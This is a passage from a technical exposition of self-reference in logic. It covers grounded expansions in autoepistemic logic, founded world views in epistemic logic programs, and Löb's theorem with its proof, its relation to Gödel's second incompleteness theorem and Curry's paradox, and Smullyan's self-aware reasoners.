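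if O(x ∧ v) ≤ v, then x ≤ v.

Suppose we remove from x all the facts that are not in v and apply O to the rest. If O restores none of the removed facts, any support they had came only from one another. A grounded x contains no such facts, so in that case nothing was removed. A *grounded fixpoint* is a grounded x for which O(x) = x.

*Groundedness in Logics With a Fixpoint Semantics* (Bogaerts, 2015) turns this into a test for autoepistemic logic. An expansion with belief state B is not grounded if B excludes a non-empty set U of worlds that the agent had no independent reason to exclude. The agent had no such reason if every premise would be true in each world in U once the agent also regarded all the worlds in U as possible.

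For Lp → p, the belief state of E({p}) excludes only the world where p is false. If the agent readmits that world, Lp becomes false, which makes the premise true there, so E({p}) is not grounded. E(∅) passes the test because it excludes no worlds. The circular expansion of {La → b, Lb → a} fails the test, since both premises become true everywhere once the agent readmits all the worlds.

For the premises {¬Lp → q, Lp → p}, the self-supporting expansion E({p}) excludes the world where only q is true. If the agent readmits that world, Lp becomes false and both premises are true there, so E({p}) fails the test even though it is minimal. For {Lp → p, ¬Lp → p}, E({p}) passes because if the agent readmits the world where p is false, ¬Lp → p is false there. This expansion is grounded but is not a stable extension in the Kleene version.

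Every stable extension is grounded, and every grounded expansion is minimal among the expansions. The test for groundedness depends only on the operator D, so rewriting premises in an equivalent form cannot change the result, as it could for strongly grounded expansions. Bogaerts also found autoepistemic theories with a clear intended belief state that the well-founded construction fails to reach. He proposed a refined construction that reaches the unique grounded expansion in those cases.

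The copier agent's belief that the repairman has arrived also passes this test. If the agent readmitted the world where he has not arrived and the copier is broken, Lp would be false, and the premise ¬Lp → q would be false in that world.

### Self-supported world views in logic programs

The same problem appeared in *epistemic logic programs*, which Michael Gelfond introduced in 1991. An ordinary logic program consists of rules, and its *stable models* are sets of atoms that satisfy the rules without circular support. For example, the rule a → a has the stable model ∅ but not {a}. The disjunction a ∨ b has two stable models, {a} and {b}. Gelfond added conditions such as La, which here means that a is true in all the program's stable models.

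These conditions refer to the stable models they help determine, so Gelfond, like Moore, used a fixed-point test. The test takes a collection W of sets of atoms and replaces each condition Lφ with "true" if φ is true in every member of W and with "false" otherwise. W is a *world view* if its members are exactly the stable models of the resulting program. Using classical models instead of stable models gives Moore's test.

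The program La → a has two world views, [∅] and [{a}], where the brackets list the stable models. In [∅] the agent believes that a is false, whereas Moore's agent would have no opinion, because stable models treat atoms without support as false. In [{a}] the agent's belief in a is supported only by itself, as it can be in Moore's logic. Stable models exclude circular support among atoms, but Gelfond's test still allows circular support that passes through L.

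Gelfond revised his definition in 2011 because of this example, and others proposed further revisions. They tested these on a shared stock of examples, without a general definition of self-support. In *Founded World Views with Autoepistemic Equilibrium Logic* (2019), Cabalar, Fandinno and Fariñas del Cerro supplied one. Their *unfounded set* is a non-empty set S of pairs ⟨X, I⟩, where I is a set of atoms and X contains the atoms whose support is in question. For each pair, no rule with an atom of X in its conclusion may meet all four of these conditions:

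1. The rule's conditions are true, given W and I.
2. The rule does not use an atom of X as a positive condition outside L.
3. No atom in the conclusion other than those in X is true in I.
4. The rule does not use, as a positive condition under L, any atom from the X of any pair in S.

A rule that met all four conditions would justify an atom of X. W is *unfounded* if there is such an S in which every I belongs to W and every X shares at least one atom with its I. Conditions 1 to 3 come from ordinary logic programming, and condition 4 deals with belief. For La → a and [{a}], the set containing only the pair ⟨{a}, {a}⟩ is unfounded, since the only rule that yields a has La as its premise.

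Condition 4 applies to all the pairs together because beliefs can support one another in a loop. The program {a ∨ b, Lb → a, La → b} has the world views [{a}, {b}] and [{a, b}]. In [{a, b}], the disjunction justifies neither atom, because the other atom already makes it true. The remaining two rules derive each atom from belief in the other. Cabalar and colleagues show that [{a, b}] is therefore unfounded, although it is a world view under both Gelfond's 2011 definition and a 2015 revision by Kahl and others.

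Two other proposals, one by Fariñas del Cerro, Herzig and Su and one by Shen and Eiter, give preference to world views with less knowledge. They reject [{a, b}] because [{a}, {b}] involves fewer beliefs. But adding the constraint ¬La → ⊥, which rules out world views in which the agent doesn't believe a, eliminates [{a}, {b}]. Both proposals then accept [{a, b}] because no competing world view remains, even though the constraint gives the agent no new reason to believe a. Parsimonious expansions have the same defect.

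Cabalar and colleagues also gave a semantics that excludes unfounded world views directly. It pairs each set I of assumed atoms with a subset H of atoms that count as derived, and La counts as derived only if a is in every H. A world view fails if the program is still satisfied when some H is smaller than its I. For the program La → a, the world view [{a}] fails because H can be empty: La is then not derived, so the rule does not require a. They proved that this semantics keeps exactly those of Gelfond's original world views that are founded.

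If every L in a program occurs under negation, the two semantics agree. Gelfond's early examples were all like this, which may be why no one noticed the problem at first. The new semantics also treats rules strictly as rules, so {La → a, ¬La → a} has no founded world view, just as the corresponding default theory has no extension. The grounded-fixpoint test, however, accepts the belief in a.

### Disputes over foundedness

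Foundedness became one of several standards for comparing definitions of a world view. *Splitting Epistemic Logic Programs* (2018) had proposed another, *epistemic splitting*. This standard requires that if the upper part of a program refers to the lower part only through L, one can solve the lower part first and then use the result in the upper part. *Founded (Auto)Epistemic Equilibrium Logic Satisfies Epistemic Splitting* (2019) showed that the founded semantics meets this standard too. The survey *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) found that five earlier semantics violate foundedness, including the two that minimize knowledge.

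Another standard, *subjective constraint monotonicity*, requires that adding a constraint on beliefs can remove world views but never create new ones. The program {a ∨ b, La → c} has the world view [{a}, {b}], in which the agent does not believe c. If we add the constraint ¬Lc → ⊥, Gelfond's 1991 semantics and the founded semantics leave no world view, but several other semantics introduce a new one, [{a, c}].

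This new world view contains no unfounded set, since a ∨ b can justify a, and La → c can then justify c. But it leaves out the alternative in which b is true instead of a, and only because the agent has to believe c. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the constraint is for. A programmer who wants to discard unsuitable world views should prefer no answer, while one who wants the program to find some way of satisfying it may welcome [{a, c}].

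*Constraint Monotonicity, Epistemic Splitting and Foundedness Can in General Be Too Strong* (2020) uses example programs to argue that all three standards can exclude world views we would want to keep. *Refining Gelfond Rationality Principle* (2025) develops an alternative called *well-supportedness*. This standard fixes the program's epistemic conditions according to the proposed world view, then requires each member of the world view to be well-supported in the resulting program. Cabalar and colleagues instead trace support across all the members at once, including support that passes through L. Everyone rejects the self-supporting answer for La → a, and the remaining disagreement is about how far a general ban on circular support should reach.

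## Löb's theorem: why proving the premise proves p

The premise Lp → p fits either expansion, so it leaves open whether an agent believes p, just as the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", leaves open its own truth value. In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a similar sentence for provability. A *Henkin sentence* is a sentence h that PA proves equivalent to □h, the claim that PA proves h. Löb showed that PA proves every Henkin sentence, even though the equivalence seems to allow either answer, since h is true if PA proves it and false if PA does not.

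### Henkin's question

Henkin asked whether the sentence h was provable or independent, but did not mention a third possibility, that PA refutes it. Halbach and Visser suggest a reason in *The Henkin Sentence*. If PA refuted h, it would prove that h is unprovable. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so PA would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

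The question did not obviously have a single answer, because logicians can code formulas as numbers in many ways and can choose different formulas to express provability. Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula is chosen. He counted a formula as expressing provability if PA proves it of exactly the sentences that PA proves. Henkin suggested simple examples of formulas that meet this condition but give opposite answers.

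For one example, let t be a term that names the sentence s, "t ≠ t, and PA proves t", and let □*x mean "x ≠ t, and PA proves x". PA refutes s because t = t. For every other sentence, □* agrees with ordinary provability, so □* meets Kreisel's condition. But □*s is s itself, so PA refutes a sentence that asserts its own "provability" in the sense of □*. The other example replaces "x ≠ t, and" with "x = t, or", which gives a sentence that PA proves.

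Henkin rejected both formulas in a 1954 review of Kreisel's paper. He argued that "provable or equal to t" is a different property from "provable", even if the same sentences have both properties. He wanted an answer for the standard formula, which states that a proof exists.

Löb (1955) gave that answer in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*. An earlier version of his paper dealt only with Henkin's sentence, and a suggestion by the referee led to the more general theorem. Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

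The general theorem settles the original question. If PA proves h ↔ □h, then it proves □h → h, the self-trust premise for h, so by Löb's theorem it proves h.

### The proof

The proof uses a *Löb sentence* for p, a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → p. Löb built it with a substitution trick due to Gödel. Let F(x) be the formula "if PA proves the result of putting x for the variable in the formula with code x, then p". Let k be the code of F(x), and let ψ be F(k). The formula with code k is F(x), so putting k for its variable gives F(k), which is ψ. So ψ is equivalent to "if PA proves ψ, then p".

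Now suppose that PA proves □p → p. Then PA proves each of the following lines. The three derivability conditions are necessitation, distribution, and □A → □□A.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → p), by the construction of ψ.
2. ψ → (□ψ → p), from line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → p)), from line 2 by condition 1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → p), from line 3 by condition 2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □p), from line 4 by condition 2.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by condition 3.
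7. □ψ → □p, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □p → p, by the supposition.
9. □ψ → p, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by condition 1.
12. p, from lines 9 and 11.

Line 7 holds for any sentence p, because the first seven lines do not use the supposition. It means that if ψ is provable, so is p. A proof of ψ is in effect a proof that if ψ is provable, then p. If PA proves ψ, it also proves that ψ is provable, so it can prove p.

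The proof uses the self-trust premise only at line 8, to replace "p is provable" with p. PA has then proved □ψ → p, which is equivalent to ψ. So it has proved ψ, and the remaining lines use this fact to obtain p.

No line assumes □p, and □ψ appears on its own only after ψ has been proved. The conclusion p is therefore not self-supporting, unlike the belief in p in the expansion E({p}). Anyone with a proof of □p → p can follow the twelve lines to get a proof of p.

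The Löb sentence also turns out to be less exotic than it looks. Since p implies □ψ → p, it implies ψ, so conditions 1 and 2 give □p → □ψ. Together with line 7, this makes □ψ equivalent to □p. We can therefore replace □ψ with □p in line 1, which gives

ψ ↔ (□p → p).

So the Löb sentence for p is equivalent to the self-trust premise for p. This is an instance of the *fixed point theorem*, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if x occurs only inside □ in a modal formula A(x), then the equation x ↔ A(x) has a solution B that doesn't contain x. GL proves B ↔ A(B), and any other solution is provably equivalent to B. For Henkin's equation x ↔ □x, any tautology is a solution.

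The proof works for any formula that satisfies the three conditions, even one that doesn't express provability, such as "x is the code of a sentence". If □p has this meaning, PA proves □p for every sentence p. The theorem is then trivial, because if PA proves □p → p, it also proves p by modus ponens.

Kreisel's refutable sentence s is not a counterexample, because □* violates condition 2. If condition 2 held, PA could derive □*s from □*(⊤ → s) and □*⊤. Since PA proves □*⊤ and refutes □*s, it would have to prove that ⊤ → s is unprovable. It would then prove its own consistency, because if PA is inconsistent, it proves everything, including ⊤ → s.

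### Curry's paradox

Löb's paper ends with an argument, now known as Curry's paradox, that seems to prove any sentence. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* illustrates it with a sentence C, "If C is true, then Santa Claus exists".

Suppose C is true. C means that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists, so Santa Claus exists. Because we supposed that C is true, we have shown only that if C is true, then Santa Claus exists. But this is C itself, so C is true and Santa Claus exists. Löb pointed out that the argument never uses the word "not", so it can also reveal an inconsistency in a formal system that has no symbol for negation.

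The proof of Löb's theorem follows Curry's argument with "provable" in place of "true", except at one step. We can infer C from the supposition that C is true, but in PA we can't infer ψ from the supposition that ψ is provable, because that would require □ψ → ψ. We can infer only that p is provable (line 7), and getting from there to p requires the self-trust premise □p → p. The paradox doesn't arise in PA because PA doesn't prove this premise for every p. When PA does prove it, the rest of Curry's argument works and gives a proof of p.

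Löb's argument also shows that PA, if consistent, has no formula Tr for which it proves Tr(A) ↔ A for every sentence A. Such a formula would satisfy all three derivability conditions, and PA would prove Tr(A) → A for every A. Löb's argument would then give a proof of every A, so PA would be inconsistent. This result is a version of Alfred Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define its own truth.

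### Gödel's second theorem

Let p be the contradiction ⊥. The self-trust premise □⊥ → ⊥ is then equivalent to ¬□⊥, the usual way of expressing that PA is consistent, meaning that it does not prove a contradiction. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves ¬□⊥, it also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In this case the Löb sentence ψ is equivalent to □ψ → ⊥, or ¬□ψ, the claim that ψ is unprovable, so ψ is Gödel's own sentence.

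Conversely, we can derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's. Suppose PA proves □p → p, and add ¬p to its axioms. The enlarged theory proves ¬□p, the statement that PA does not prove p. But PA fails to prove p exactly when adding ¬p to PA produces no contradiction, so the enlarged theory proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, which means that PA proves p.

This second proof explains why trusting oneself about a single sentence is such a strong commitment. Accepting □p → p means accepting that if p is false, PA does not prove it. Someone who keeps this premise and adds ¬p to PA must therefore also accept that PA + ¬p is consistent, but no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

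A theory's inability to prove its own consistency is no evidence against it. In *Forever Undecided*, Smullyan (1987) points out that a proof of consistency within the theory would give no reassurance, since an inconsistent theory can prove anything, including its own consistency. He compares relying on such a proof to trusting people because they say they always tell the truth.

### Which instances a theory can prove

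By Löb's theorem, PA proves □p → p only if it proves p. The converse also holds, since p implies any conditional that ends in p. So PA proves the self-trust premise for exactly the sentences it proves.

Gödel had noticed part of this in 1933, when he remarked that a system containing arithmetic cannot prove □p → p for every p, because the instance for a false equation would amount to a proof of consistency. His argument shows only that some instances are unprovable, while Löb's theorem identifies all of the unprovable ones, including instances for true sentences. For example, PA cannot prove the strengthened finite Ramsey theorem, a true statement about colorings of finite sets, so it also cannot prove that if this theorem is provable in PA, then it is true.

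A consistent theory can even refute an instance of "if this theory proves p, then p". Let PA⁺ be PA with the extra axiom □⊥, where □ still refers to provability in PA. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove ¬□⊥, so PA⁺ is consistent too, even though its extra axiom, that PA is inconsistent, is false. PA⁺ can prove that it proves everything PA does, so it proves that PA⁺ proves ⊥. It also proves ¬⊥, as every theory does. It therefore refutes the claim that if PA⁺ proves ⊥, then ⊥.

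### The rule, the axiom and a false conditional

It is easy to confuse Löb's theorem with two other statements that look like it:

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| If PA proves □p → p, then PA proves p. | Löb's rule, a fact about PA |
| □(□p → p) → □p | Löb's axiom, a theorem of PA for every p |
| (□p → p) → □p | false whenever p is unprovable |

The third statement is that if the self-trust premise is true, then p is provable. Suppose p is 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, □p is false, so □p → p is true and the third statement is false. The third statement is equivalent to □p in propositional logic. If □p is true, the statement is true because its consequent is true. If □p is false, then □p → p is true, so the whole statement is false. Accepting it for every p would therefore mean claiming that PA proves everything.

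The supposition in Löb's theorem is that □p → p has a proof, and the mistake comes from supposing only that it is true. The twelve-line argument needs the proof because line 11 applies necessitation to ψ, and necessitation applies only to theorems. If □p → p were merely true, line 10 would show that ψ is true, but not that it is provable.

Löb's axiom avoids the mistake because its antecedent is □(□p → p), the claim that the premise is provable. The axiom is Löb's rule stated as a theorem of PA, and we can derive each from the other. To get the rule from the axiom, suppose PA proves □p → p. By necessitation, PA also proves □(□p → p), so the axiom gives □p. From □p and □p → p, p follows.

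Going from the rule to the axiom takes a little more work. Let S be the axiom □(□p → p) → □p. By the rule, it is enough to show that PA proves □S → S. So suppose, reasoning inside PA, that □S and □(□p → p) are both true:

1. □□(□p → p), from □(□p → p) by condition 3.
2. □□p, from □S and line 1 by condition 2.
3. □p, from □(□p → p) and line 2 by condition 2.

So □S implies that if □(□p → p), then □p. In other words, □S implies S. This is self-trust about S, so by Löb's rule PA proves S, which is the formal version of the rule.

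### Possible worlds and end worlds

The modal logic GL has a simpler proof of Löb's axiom that needs neither self-reference nor arithmetic. The proof uses possible worlds and an accessibility relation between them. □A is true at a world w if A is true at every world accessible from w. The worlds and the relation form a *frame*.

In a GL frame, the relation is *transitive*: if v is accessible from w and u is accessible from v, then u is accessible from w. The frame also has no infinite chain of worlds in which each is accessible from the one before. No world is accessible from itself, because repeating that world would produce an infinite chain. Extending any chain eventually leads to an *end world*, from which no world is accessible.

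Suppose □(□p → p) is true at w. Then □p → p is true at every world accessible from w. We want to show that p is also true at all of these worlds.

If an end world is accessible from w, □p is vacuously true there because no worlds are accessible from it. □p → p is also true there, so p is true. The next level down contains the worlds accessible from w that have only end worlds accessible from them. By transitivity, those end worlds are also accessible from w, so p is true at each of them. This makes □p true at the lower level, and p follows there too. The argument continues down towards w one level at a time.

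Frames can be infinite, so the general argument is by contradiction. Suppose p is false at some world v₁ accessible from w. Since □p → p is true at v₁, □p is false there, so p is false at some world v₂ accessible from v₁. By transitivity, v₂ is accessible from w, so the same reasoning gives a world v₃, and so on. The result is an infinite chain, which a GL frame does not allow.

Without the ban on infinite chains, Löb's axiom can fail. Suppose a frame has a single world, which is accessible from itself, and p is false there. Then □p is false, so □p → p is true, and hence □(□p → p) is true. Löb's axiom fails because □(□p → p) is true while □p is false. In this frame, □p is true only if p is already true at the world. In a GL frame, □p is true at the end worlds without any prior assumption about p.

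Löb's axiom, □(□p → p) → □p, can hold at a world where (□p → p) → □p is false. Suppose that only v is accessible from w, that no world is accessible from v, and that p is false at v. Then □p is false at w, so □p → p is true there and (□p → p) → □p is false. At v, □p is vacuously true and p is false, so □p → p is false. This makes □(□p → p) false at w, and Löb's axiom therefore holds at w. The self-trust premise □p → p is provable at a world only if it is true at every accessible world, and its truth at the first world does not guarantee this.

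Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL's theorems are exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every such frame, and that it is enough to consider finite trees. In 1976, Robert Solovay simulated these trees in PA to show that if a modal formula fails at the root of one, its atoms can be replaced with arithmetical sentences so that PA cannot prove the resulting formula. A small diagram like the two-world frame can therefore show that a principle about provability is not a general theorem of PA.

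### Reasoners who believe things about their own beliefs

Nothing in the proof of Löb's theorem requires □ to mean provability. Smullyan applied the same argument to reasoners whose beliefs grow as they draw conclusions. With L for belief, he defined several types of reasoner, each with more self-knowledge than the one before:

- A reasoner of *type 1* believes all tautologies, and believes q whenever he believes both p and p → q.
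- A reasoner of *type 2* also believes that his beliefs are closed in this way. He believes L(p → q) → (Lp → Lq) for all p and q.
- A reasoner of *type 3* is also *normal*, which means that if he believes p, he believes Lp.
- A reasoner of *type 4* also believes that he is normal. He believes Lp → LLp for every p.

A type 4 reasoner thus satisfies the three derivability conditions with L in place of □. Smullyan stopped at type 4 because such a reasoner already believes he is of type 4.

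The reasoner still needs a Löb sentence, which Smullyan supplies through a conversation. The reasoner visits an island where every inhabitant is either a knight, who makes only true statements, or a knave, who makes only false ones. He meets a native. Let k be the sentence "this native is a knight". The reasoner believes that k is true if and only if whatever the native says is true. Suppose the native tells him, "If you ever believe that I am a knight, then p." The reasoner now believes k ↔ (Lk → p), so k is a Löb sentence for p.

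If the reasoner also believes Lp → p, he can argue as follows. If he believed the native was a knight, he would believe the native's statement. He would also be aware that he believed the native was a knight, so he would come to believe p. Then p would be true, by Lp → p. So if he believes the native is a knight, p is true. This is what the native told him, so he concludes that the native is a knight. He notices that he believes this, and concludes p.

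Smullyan tells the story of a patient whose doctor says a cure will work if the patient believes in it, which makes the belief self-fulfilling. The argument only requires the reasoner to believe Lp → p, for whatever reason.

A *reflexive* reasoner has a Löb sentence for every p, whether or not he has met any islanders. A *modest* reasoner believes Lp → p only when he believes p. By Löb's theorem, every reflexive reasoner of type 4 is modest. A *conceited* reasoner believes Lp → p for every p. If he is also reflexive and of type 4, he believes everything.

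The term "modest" is slightly misleading, because it describes which pairs of beliefs a reasoner has and doesn't imply that he is cautious or doubts himself. A reasoner could become modest by believing p after he has decided to trust himself about p, and an inconsistent reasoner is modest because he believes every p.

Smullyan also shows how Gödel's theorem gets stronger as the reasoner gains self-knowledge. Suppose a native says, "You will never believe that I am a knight." The reasoner then believes k ↔ ¬Lk. If he is of type 1 and trusts himself about k, he also believes Lk → k. He concludes ¬Lk, and then k, so he believes k while believing that he does not believe it. Smullyan calls such a reasoner *peculiar*. His beliefs are not contradictory yet, because a type 1 reasoner may fail to notice that he believes k. A type 3 reasoner does notice, so he believes both Lk and ¬Lk, which makes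 him inconsistent. A type 4 reasoner becomes inconsistent just by believing that he is consistent.

A visitor who hears the native's remark can avoid believing k ↔ ¬Lk by doubting that every islander is a knight or a knave. But the corresponding equivalence in PA is a theorem, so rejecting it would mean rejecting some arithmetic.

Henkin's question also has a version on the island. Suppose a native tells a reflexive type 4 reasoner, "You will believe that I am a knight." The reasoner believes k ↔ Lk, hence Lk → k, so by Löb's theorem he believes k. The native's statement is therefore true, and he is a knight. If the native instead says, "You will never believe that I am a knave," the reasoner believes L¬k → ¬k, so by the same theorem he believes ¬k. The statement is therefore false, and the native is a knave.

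A reasoner of *type G* is a type 4 reasoner who believes that he is modest, so for every p he believes L(Lp → p) → Lp, which is Löb's axiom with L in place of □. Smullyan shows that a type 4 reasoner is modest exactly when he believes he is modest, and exactly when he is reflexive. A type 4 reasoner who satisfies Löb's axiom therefore has a Löb sentence for every proposition.

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) applies the result to the standard logics of knowledge and belief. The proof needs a Löb sentence, axiom K, axiom 4 and necessitation. KD45, the usual logic of belief, has all of these except the Löb sentence. It also assumes that the agent's beliefs are consistent, so ¬L⊥ is a theorem. This is equivalent to L⊥ → ⊥, so adding Löb sentences makes KD45 inconsistent, for the same reason that adding □⊥ → ⊥ as an axiom makes GL inconsistent.

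The problem is even worse in S4 and S5 when they are used as logics of knowledge, because they have Lp → p as an axiom for every p. With Löb sentences, they therefore prove Lp, and hence p, for every p.

Ahrenbach concludes that these axioms are unsuitable for agents who can reason about self-referential sentences, as most people can. Excluding such sentences can keep a logic consistent, but he considers this a serious limitation. He also argues that epistemic logicians already accept self-reference when they define common knowledge of p as a statement C that is equivalent to "p is true, and everyone knows C".

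The comparison with common knowledge is weaker than it looks. C occurs only in a positive position in the definition of common knowledge, and S5 remains consistent with common knowledge added. Löb's argument, however, depends on ψ occurring in the antecedent of a conditional in the Löb sentence. A logic can therefore allow the first kind of self-reference without the second. But Ahrenbach is still right on the main point, that an agent with the axioms of KD45 stays consistent only if it does not accept a Löb sentence for ⊥.

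## Why a stable believer escapes Löb's theorem

An agent with the belief set E(∅) believes Lp → p but does not believe p. By contrast, Löb's theorem implies that PA proves □p → p only if it proves p. Every stable set contains Lφ → φ for every sentence φ, so a consistent stable agent believes this implication even for the sentences φ that it does not believe.

### Two routes to the conditional

A stable agent gets Lφ → φ from φ if it believes φ, and otherwise from ¬Lφ.

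PA can prove □p → p only by the first route, which is to prove p. The second route would require a proof of ¬□p, and if PA is consistent, it never proves that a sentence is unprovable in PA. Löb's theorem rules out any other route, because it shows that PA proves □p → p only when it proves p.

GL implies that a consistent theory cannot prove of any sentence that it fails to prove it. Let ◇A abbreviate ¬□¬A, which means that the theory does not refute A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that GL proves □◇A → □B for all A and B, so a theory that proves even one sentence to be irrefutable proves everything. An inconsistent theory refutes every sentence, so a proof that A is irrefutable yields a proof that the theory is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the theory must then be inconsistent. A consistent stable agent, by contrast, believes ¬Lφ for every φ that it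 does not believe.

When an agent accepts Lp → p because it believes ¬Lp, its self-trust is nearly empty. In the same way, someone who has never bought a lottery ticket can truthfully say that every ticket they bought has won. The agent takes no risk by accepting the conditional, because it could derive p from it only if it also had Lp.

Self-trust is more demanding for sentences that the agent does believe. In the paradox of the preface, an author believes every statement in a book but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. A stable agent cannot consistently make this seemingly reasonable admission, because its beliefs include the conjunction of all the statements, which contradicts the admission.

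### Turning a belief into a premise

Adding a theorem to the axioms of an ordinary theory changes nothing, since the theory could already prove it, but in autoepistemic logic, adding a belief to the premises can change which expansions exist. The empty premise set has only one expansion, E(∅), which contains Lp → p. Adding Lp → p as a premise makes E({p}) an expansion too.

A sceptical reasoner then loses the belief ¬Lp because it adopted as a premise something it already believed. Sceptical reasoning in this logic therefore violates *cautious monotony*, the principle that adding one of your conclusions to your premises should not make you lose any of the others.

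Moore explained the difference in terms of support. When Lp → p is a by-product, it has to come from ¬Lp, from p, or from other beliefs that have their own support. When it is a premise, it needs no support and can help support other beliefs. An agent with this premise and an agent with no premises can both have the belief set E(∅). The only difference is that the agent with the premise could have E({p}) instead.

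Marek and colleagues describe E(S) as everything that follows in the modal logic S5 from S together with ¬Lφ for each L-free sentence φ that S does not entail. S5 has Lφ → φ as an axiom for every φ, so the agent can use self-trust anywhere in its reasoning, but it gains no beliefs about the world beyond the consequences of S.

When S is empty, for example, the assumptions include ¬Lp, so Lp → p is never useful. But if the agent uses S5 in McDermott and Doyle's equation, every consistent stable set is an expansion of the empty premise set. The axioms are the same in both cases, but S determines the assumptions in the first, whereas in the second they depend on the candidate T, and a candidate that contains p does not include the assumption ¬Lp.

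### The missing line in Löb's proof

Apart from propositional logic, the proof of Löb's theorem uses the three derivability conditions, the self-trust premise and a Löb sentence. Consider a consistent stable set T that does not contain p:

- Necessitation is Stalnaker's second condition, that if φ is in T, so is Lφ.
- T contains L(φ → ψ) → (Lφ → Lψ). If φ → ψ and φ are both in T, then so are ψ and Lψ. If one of them is missing, T contains the sentence saying that the agent does not believe it, and the conditional follows from that.
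- T contains Lφ → LLφ, by a similar argument.
- T contains Lp → p.

The only part of Löb's proof missing here is the Löb sentence, a sentence ψ for which T contains ψ ↔ (Lψ → p). PA has one for every p, but constructing it requires naming sentences and describing substitution, and the language of autoepistemic logic has no means of doing either.

Moore noticed a related consequence of using an operator. If belief were a predicate that applied to names of sentences, a sentence could use its own name to say that it is believed. The agent's beliefs about the world would not settle whether it believed this sentence. With the operator L, they settle all its other beliefs, because the kernel of a stable set determines the rest of the set.

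T cannot contain a suitable equivalence even by accident. Suppose T contains ψ ↔ (Lψ → p). If ψ is in T, then Lψ is in T, and p follows, contrary to what we assumed about T. If ψ is not in T, then ¬Lψ is in T. This entails Lψ → p, which gives ψ, so ψ is in T, which is a contradiction.

Conversely, if T contains p, any sentence in T can serve as ψ, because both sides of the equivalence are in T. So a consistent stable set contains a Löb sentence for p exactly when it contains p. Therefore, if the premises entail such a sentence, every consistent expansion contains p.

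In GL, the formula □p → p is itself a Löb sentence for p. The corresponding formula for a stable agent, Lp → p, which we call χ, is not a Löb sentence for p because the agent believes χ without believing p. T contains both χ and Lχ, so within T the equivalence χ ↔ (Lχ → p) reduces to p, which T does not contain.

The agent even believes that Löb's axiom is false for p. It believes L(Lp → p), because it knows that it trusts itself about p, and it believes ¬Lp. In Smullyan's terms, it is a conceited reasoner of type 4, and it stays consistent because it is not reflexive.

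Perlis (1988) argues in *Languages with Self-Reference II* that an intelligent reasoner needs self-reference. The reasoner should be able to think that some of its beliefs are false, or to state a rule such as "if the subject becomes plural, so should the verb". Such rules are about sentences in general and what happens when one expression replaces another.

Perlis also shows that modal operators offer no protection once a language can express substitution. Suppose that, for any formulas P, Q and A, the formula Sub(P, Q, A) is equivalent to the result of replacing every occurrence of A in P, except the last, with Q. Now consider

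Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P).

To carry out the substitution, we replace the first two P's in ¬Sub(P, P, P) with ¬Sub(P, P, P). The result is the negation of the formula we started with, so the formula is equivalent to its own negation, a contradiction that does not involve belief.

A more careful treatment of substitution avoids the contradiction but still produces a sentence b equivalent to ¬Lb. Perlis proves that a theory with such a sentence is inconsistent if it is fully introspective, which includes meeting Stalnaker's second and third conditions. If the theory contains b, it contains Lb by the second condition, but it also contains ¬Lb, which is equivalent to b. If it does not contain b, it contains ¬Lb by the third condition, and hence b.

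A stable agent therefore escapes Löb's theorem because its language is limited. Its introspection doesn't protect it, and in fact makes it more vulnerable to self-reference than PA. PA contains sentences equivalent to their own unprovability, but it has no third condition to turn them into contradictions.

### Which theory the operator describes

Perlis gives an example of how learning about your beliefs can change them. An agent has exactly two beliefs, A and B. If it comes to believe that it has exactly two beliefs, it has three, and the new one is false. If it had instead come to believe that it has at least two beliefs, the new belief would be true. So information about an agent's beliefs may describe its beliefs either before or after it learns the information.

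The same ambiguity affects "if this theory proves p, then p". If we add □p → p to PA as a new axiom, where □ means provability in PA, the enlarged theory need not prove p. For example, if p is ⊥, the new axiom means that PA is consistent. All the axioms are true of the natural numbers, so the enlarged theory does not prove ⊥. Löb's theorem does not apply here because □ refers to provability in PA, not in the enlarged theory.

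The enlarged theory proves p exactly when PA proves (□p → p) → p, which is equivalent to ¬p → □p. This can happen even if PA does not prove p. For example, let p be ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. If p is false, PA proves everything, including p, and PA can prove this implication. Adding "if PA proves that it is consistent, then it is consistent" to PA therefore gives a theory that proves PA is consistent.

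Perlis regards self-trust about particular subjects as a normal part of commonsense reasoning. An agent might have good grounds for believing "if I believe I have an elder brother, then I have one" without believing that it has an elder brother. Löb's theorem rules this out if belief is provability in the agent's own theory. But Perlis proves that any consistent theory that does not mention belief stays consistent when we add any number of premises of the form Lβ → β or β → Lβ, provided that β does not contain L. The proof takes a model of the original theory and counts Lβ as true exactly when β is true in it, which makes all the new premises true.

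This proof interprets belief as truth, so it shows that the premises are compatible but does not describe an agent that keeps track of its own conclusions. Perlis wanted a belief predicate for which the theory also proves Lα exactly when it proves α. The paper leaves open whether any such predicate allows the theory to prove Lβ → β for a sentence β that it does not prove.

A formula of the kind Henkin rejected partly answers this question. Let Lx mean "PA proves x, and x is not the sentence 0 = 1". PA then proves Lα for exactly the sentences α that it proves. It also proves ¬L(0 = 1), and therefore L(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. The same construction works for any finite list of unprovable sentences. Löb's theorem does not apply because this L does not distribute over implication. Henkin fairly objected that such a predicate has the wrong meaning, even though it is true of the right sentences.

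A theory can also contain the premise in the stronger sense, where "this theory" includes the premise. The construction that gives Löb sentences also gives a sentence r that says "if PA together with r proves p, then p". PA together with r proves p exactly when PA proves r → p, so in symbols

r ↔ (□(r → p) → p).

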